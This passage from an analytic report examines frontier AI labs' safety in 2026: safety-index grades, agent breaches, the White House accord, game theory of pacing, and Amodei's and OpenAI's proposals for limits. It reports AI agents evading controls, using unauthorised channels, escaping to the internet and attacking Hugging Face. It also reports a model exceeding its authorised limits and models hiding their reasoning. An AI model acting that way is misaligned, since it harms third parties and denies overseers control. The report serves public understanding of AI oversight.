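| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI would have passed with another 0.05. But the top three companies scored well above the rest. No company got above a D+ in existential safety, which covers each company's plans for controlling much stronger AI.

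NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that the French company Mistral, which came last, said the scoring didn't suit its way of developing AI because it releases open-weight models. That objection is fair for the indicators that reward control over a released model. But Mistral also ignored FLI's survey, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework. Google DeepMind complained about an earlier edition, in July 2025, that the scoring left out some of its safety work.

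The labs could make a stronger objection about FLI's own position. FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed FLI's statement calling for that ban and whether it answered FLI's survey. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the group that accused OpenAI of intimidation. The graders also choose their own weights, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much any of this affected the result.

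These problems matter less because the ranking doesn't depend on them. Two of the 37 indicators can't explain a two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, and a harsh grader would probably lower every company's score. The index is reasonable evidence about which labs disclose and plan more than others, but weaker evidence about whether a C+ is good enough, since that depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

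FLI also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before it went into broad use inside the company. FLI published the index on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

### Agents that left their tests

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. The following week OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with some of their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), explained that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, found weaknesses in the company's research systems and reached the internet. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

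To its credit, OpenAI identified itself within days. But experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have broken its own framework. The dispute had started in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Critics said the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it could. That answer would not cover the models in the July attack, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

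OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This either broke the letter of the framework or exposed a gap in it. In both cases the fourth step had failed, because safeguards can't stop an unmonitored model.

OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework. It now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing cost. It also paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of building and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The extra spending on monitoring is the kind of change in conduct that safety-washing lacks, though it came only after the harm.

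The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The report describes the work as divided among existing teams, so the disagreement may partly be over what counts as disbanding.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic discovered its own models' breaches after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed three victims on 30 July, in incidents that went back to April. Anthropic, the lab with the best safety grade, therefore went up to three months without noticing that its models had broken into other people's computers.

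In its letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, which explains how the models got out but not why they attacked what they found. Meta and Google had incidents too, so the problem is industry-wide.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

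The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important respect, because someone outside each company is supposed to check whether it complies. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's task force for the accord gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. By early January, anyone will be able to see which companies met this first deadline.

Hiring an auditor is easier than ensuring a serious audit. Anthropic's rules for its own outside reviewers show what that would require. Reviewers can't hold a financial interest in the company, their income shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar firms, and they may publish criticism that it dislikes. If the lab chose and paid the accord auditor, and the auditor only confirmed that the lab followed its own procedures, that auditor could have approved OpenAI's paperwork in June. The auditor would have needed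 access to the test systems and the technical skill to notice that nobody was monitoring the model.

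## Whether the labs will slow down

Hiring an auditor doesn't limit how fast a lab builds. When critics complain about speed, labs tend to answer that they would slow down if the others did. Anthropic wrote a version of that condition into its safety framework, and OpenAI wants common standards so that a cautious lab doesn't fall behind. In giving this answer, the labs concede that they are moving faster than they would choose to. They may mean it and still not slow down, if each is waiting for the others.

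### When trust is enough

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, alone or by agreement. Suppose two labs can each pace or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, and a lab that paces while its rival races gets 1. The outcome then depends on what a lab gets by racing while its rival paces. Suppose it gets 3, because it wins the market but lives with the danger it created.

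| | The rival paces | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The lab paces** | 4 | 1 |
| **The lab races** | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are the lab's own payoffs, and its rival faces the same table. A lab that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too, and a lab that expects its rival to race should race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Neither lab wants to cheat, but each is afraid of holding back alone. If *q* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is the better choice when

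4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > 1/2.

More labs make this harder. If there are five labs and one racing spoils the result for everyone, each lab needs a better-than-even chance that all four of its rivals will pace. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to pace.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 5, because the winner takes a huge prize and doesn't much fear the danger.

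| | The rival paces | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The lab paces** | 4 | 1 |
| **The lab races** | 5 | 2 |

Each lab now does better by 1 if it races, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs end up with 2 although both would prefer 4. Trust doesn't help, because a lab would gain by racing even if it were certain its rival would pace. An agreement holds only if the penalty for breaking it, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, is greater than 1. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.

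Labs need verification in both cases. In the stag hunt, it reassures each lab that the others are slowing down. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes punishment possible, because nobody can penalise a lab for racing without detecting it.

Labs also compete repeatedly, so if one cheats, the others could punish it themselves by going back to racing. With these payoffs, that threat is enough to deter cheating if there is at least a one-in-three chance that each round will be followed by another. But the threat fails if a lab can gain a lead that nobody can overtake by racing for a single round, and some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce such a lead.

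A lab head who thinks a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone, including him, should prefer slowing down together with rivals to winning a race. Altman's and Amodei's warnings therefore suggest that they face a stag hunt, a situation in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, and that they mainly need reassurance that their rivals will slow down too. If they refused to slow down even when they could check on their rivals, that would be evidence that they would rather win the race.

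### The pause of 2023 that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the main developers. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

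On paper, the letter's proposed pause suited either payoff table, because it covered everyone, included verification, and called for governments to step in if the labs didn't act. At an MIT event that April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He agreed that safety work needed more rigour as models improved, and said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a New York Times podcast that he saw no effective way to pause without governments. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would simply benefit China.

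No lab paused, and in May Google announced that it was already training its next model, Gemini. Pichai's answer was reasonable for the head of a single company. But a chief executive who held that view could have asked governments to step in, as the letter proposed.

Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time to set up audits and regulators, which didn't require stronger models. Amodei is now asking Congress for both, and that work could have started three years earlier.

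### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was a more modest request than the one in 2023, since they asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown. It also carried a different kind of authority because the employees were asking for limits on their own work, while most people who signed the 2023 letter didn't work at the labs they wanted to stop.

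On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had then attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

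His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

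Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own. This was a sensible first step because evaluators provide the verification that both payoff tables require. The second step faces a legal obstacle because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, even for good reasons. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

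Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported access for evaluators. Musk also backed the idea, but Zuckerberg didn't. ETV Bharat reported that he implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A lab can be careful with each of its own models and still set a pace that nobody else can safely match.

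In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's lead doesn't make Amodei wrong, but a limit that kept every lab in its present position would benefit Anthropic most.

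### The weeks that followed

The labs kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

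OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Altman endorsed pacing, called for common measurements and for national and international standards. It also put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved. Spending plans didn't shrink. In its October share filing, Anthropic disclosed long-term computing contracts that it mostly can't cancel.

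None of this strictly contradicts what the lab heads said in September. Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training, and a model released in September had finished most of its training before his essay. The computing contracts are harder to reconcile with a slowdown because they commit a company to pay for years of growth, although it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

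### What the labs held back

Labs did stop some work in 2026, beyond Anthropic's slow release of Mythos in the spring.

| 2026 | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
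| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not announced |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each frontier-advancing model to improve its successors | 14 days after training |

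OpenAI's September pause was a reaction to an incident in which an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reports. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but they didn't quantify it or say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI was also reacting to an observed failure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't stayed reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

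Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the new model's security and alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, will join them. Those transfers may matter more than the date because they change what people work on. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei admits that this will make up some of the lost time.

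The Tech Trenches blogger asks how outsiders could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to proceed. He adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share filing, as a risk to investors. He accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal penalties. But rivals can't respond to a delay they have no way to confirm, so even a real sacrifice does little to build trust unless evaluators can vouch for it.

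### Two essays on one day

On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay. Hours later, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they would limit | The use of new models to build their successors, and models above certain levels of capability | How far AI exceeds people |
| How to measure it | By thresholds that a qualified agency would set | By "perplexity", alongside other evaluations |
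| What a lab must show to go on | Matching improvements in safety and security | Adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor the model |
| Who enforces it | Government, with licensed testers and evaluators inside the labs | They don't say |

Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. Labs couldn't use a new model with significantly greater abilities to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend that wait substantially. Finally, government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching progress on safety. He prefers this to a cap on the computing power that labs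 use for research, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

Amodei still rejects a full stop. He wants labs to slow down enough to get safely through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

In OpenAI's much shorter essay, Altman and Brockman start from a different worry. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that this "is not a natural position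 for me to be excited about".

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He's right that a limit forbids nothing today if it has no number and can rise whenever confidence does. But requiring a lab to demonstrate safeguards before it crosses a threshold would really constrain it if someone other than the lab judged the demonstration.

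### Measuring intelligence by guessing words

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its progress on the measure, even though this information is commercially sensitive.

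Perplexity is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall smoothly as models improve, so a lab could tell when it was nearing a threshold. But scores from different labs aren't directly comparable, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. One reason is that labs divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1 in 64. If the first treats the word as one piece, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the second splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, though both predicted the word equally well. Labs could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text.

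Even then, perplexity couldn't measure how far an AI system is ahead of humans in the sense Altman and Brockman care about, because people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next word. It also misses much of what makes an agent dangerous. Reinforcement learning, better tools and running hundreds of copies together can all make a system more capable without improving its ability to predict text. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations too, and it would have to rely mostly on those.

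The condition for passing the first threshold is better chosen. Altman and Brockman want it to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably see what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this condition to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. If models are already hiding their reasoning, as insiders told Axios, a strict version of this test might stop some labs today.

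### Who would enforce the limits

Amodei's plan suits the prisoner's dilemma, because a regulator that can block a model takes away the reward for racing. OpenAI's plan, as it stands, suits only the stag hunt. Altman and Brockman complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Shared measurements would help them find out, but wouldn't deter a lab that preferred to win the race.

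OpenAI's leaders were more specific in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international body that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, and raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The 2026 essay proposes neither a limit on growth nor a body to enforce one.

They also didn't offer to match Anthropic's steps. OpenAI had copied the promise on evaluators in September. If they had pledged to adopt the 14-day wait as soon as Anthropic's evaluators confirmed it, they would have turned "we would slow down if the others did" into an offer that somebody could accept.

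Government enforcement has its own difficulties. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Amodei partly anticipates this by asking for a well-defined administrative process instead of secretive decisions. thezvi likes the proposed risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a reluctant lab couldn't easily game.

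A waiting period is easier to check than a judgement about risk. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab file a hash of a model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and changing even one weight would change it, so the auditor could confirm the date without holding the model. The hash wouldn't reveal whether the lab used the model for anything else during the wait. To check that, evaluators would need to see records of what the lab's computers were running.

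### How much time the delays buy

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His own proposals would probably provide much less time than that.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effects using a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the project's latest model to a later milestone, the arrival of superintelligence.

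| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | | |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the last row cover waits of 60 to 90 days. They are medians of very wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The two analyses also use the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

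The delays are short because research goes on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research *g* times as fast, and the lab waits *W* days before using it. The time lost is

*W* × (1 − 1/*g*).

If the new model would speed up research by 20%, a 60-day wait sets the lab back only 10 days. If it would double the speed, the wait sets the lab back 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows a lab most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to study it. This is an advantage over a one-off delay, and the lost days add up over successive models.

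In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In September he had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. If Claude reached a decisive level of ability after six more generations, six 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

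Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because losing six weeks of a short lead may do Anthropic serious commercial harm but hardly change when dangerous abilities arrive. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At double speed, a lab that stopped all work for six weeks would still make almost 1.8 years of ordinary progress that year.

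Lifland still thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile practice, and he supports several of Amodei's legal proposals. His main disagreement is over how much to slow down. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he wants labs to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal.

### Whether the rules would serve the leaders

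Other critics think the proposals go too far or favour the wrong people. In 2025 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means a leading company shaping an industry's rules to protect itself. Le Pogam similarly complains that large labs with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture tends to happen slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open, UA.News reports.

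The leaked draft bill of October shows that not all of it happens in the open. But the proposals of 30 November would be a poor way to shut out small competitors. They apply only to frontier companies, let states go further, and leave those companies liable for harm they cause. A company just below the frontier that plans to catch up is most likely to suffer, because a capability threshold would stop it at the same point as the leaders and it would have less money to prove its model safe.

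### Benefits and China

Slowing down also delays whatever good the technology would do. Amodei takes this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 21 million deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.26 percentage points. The reduction would depend on how the labs used the time, and a lab that spent it preparing its next training run would reduce the risk very little.

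The most common objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this by estimating how much Chinese labs depend on American ones. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs make up roughly 6.5 of those months by training on American models' answers, which leaves them 6 to 7 months behind.

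In these estimates, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of progress. America's sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each halving of it would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. If American labs gave up half of their computing power, and copying was still worth 6.5 months to China, they would keep a lead of about 3 months. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would disappear, so they have some room to slow down, but not much.

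Longer delays before release would be less of a disadvantage, because Chinese labs would also have to wait for new models to copy. But delaying a release doesn't slow the work inside the American labs, so it isn't really pacing. Copying also won't stay this useful indefinitely. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them.

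Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China with tighter export controls. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he backs three bills, which would track Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of more advanced chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports all three. If the bills worked, American labs would have more time to spend on safety, but the bills wouldn't stop them from building faster instead. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, no plausible American lead is long enough and a deal with China becomes necessary.

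### The White House

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, days after saying the country wouldn't slow down. The accord he signed with the labs that month lets each company set its own pace. His government also agreed with China that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel falls far short of a treaty, but inspectors and diplomats would need something like it first.

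His government has also forced AI models offline itself, shutting down two of America's most capable models worldwide for 18 days in June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Officials cited a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. So the government can already force a lab to stop, without a published threshold or a waiting period. Rasser wants choices between inaction and a shutdown, which is roughly what Amodei's proposed law would provide.

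Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made such a law more likely, according to The Business Times. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.
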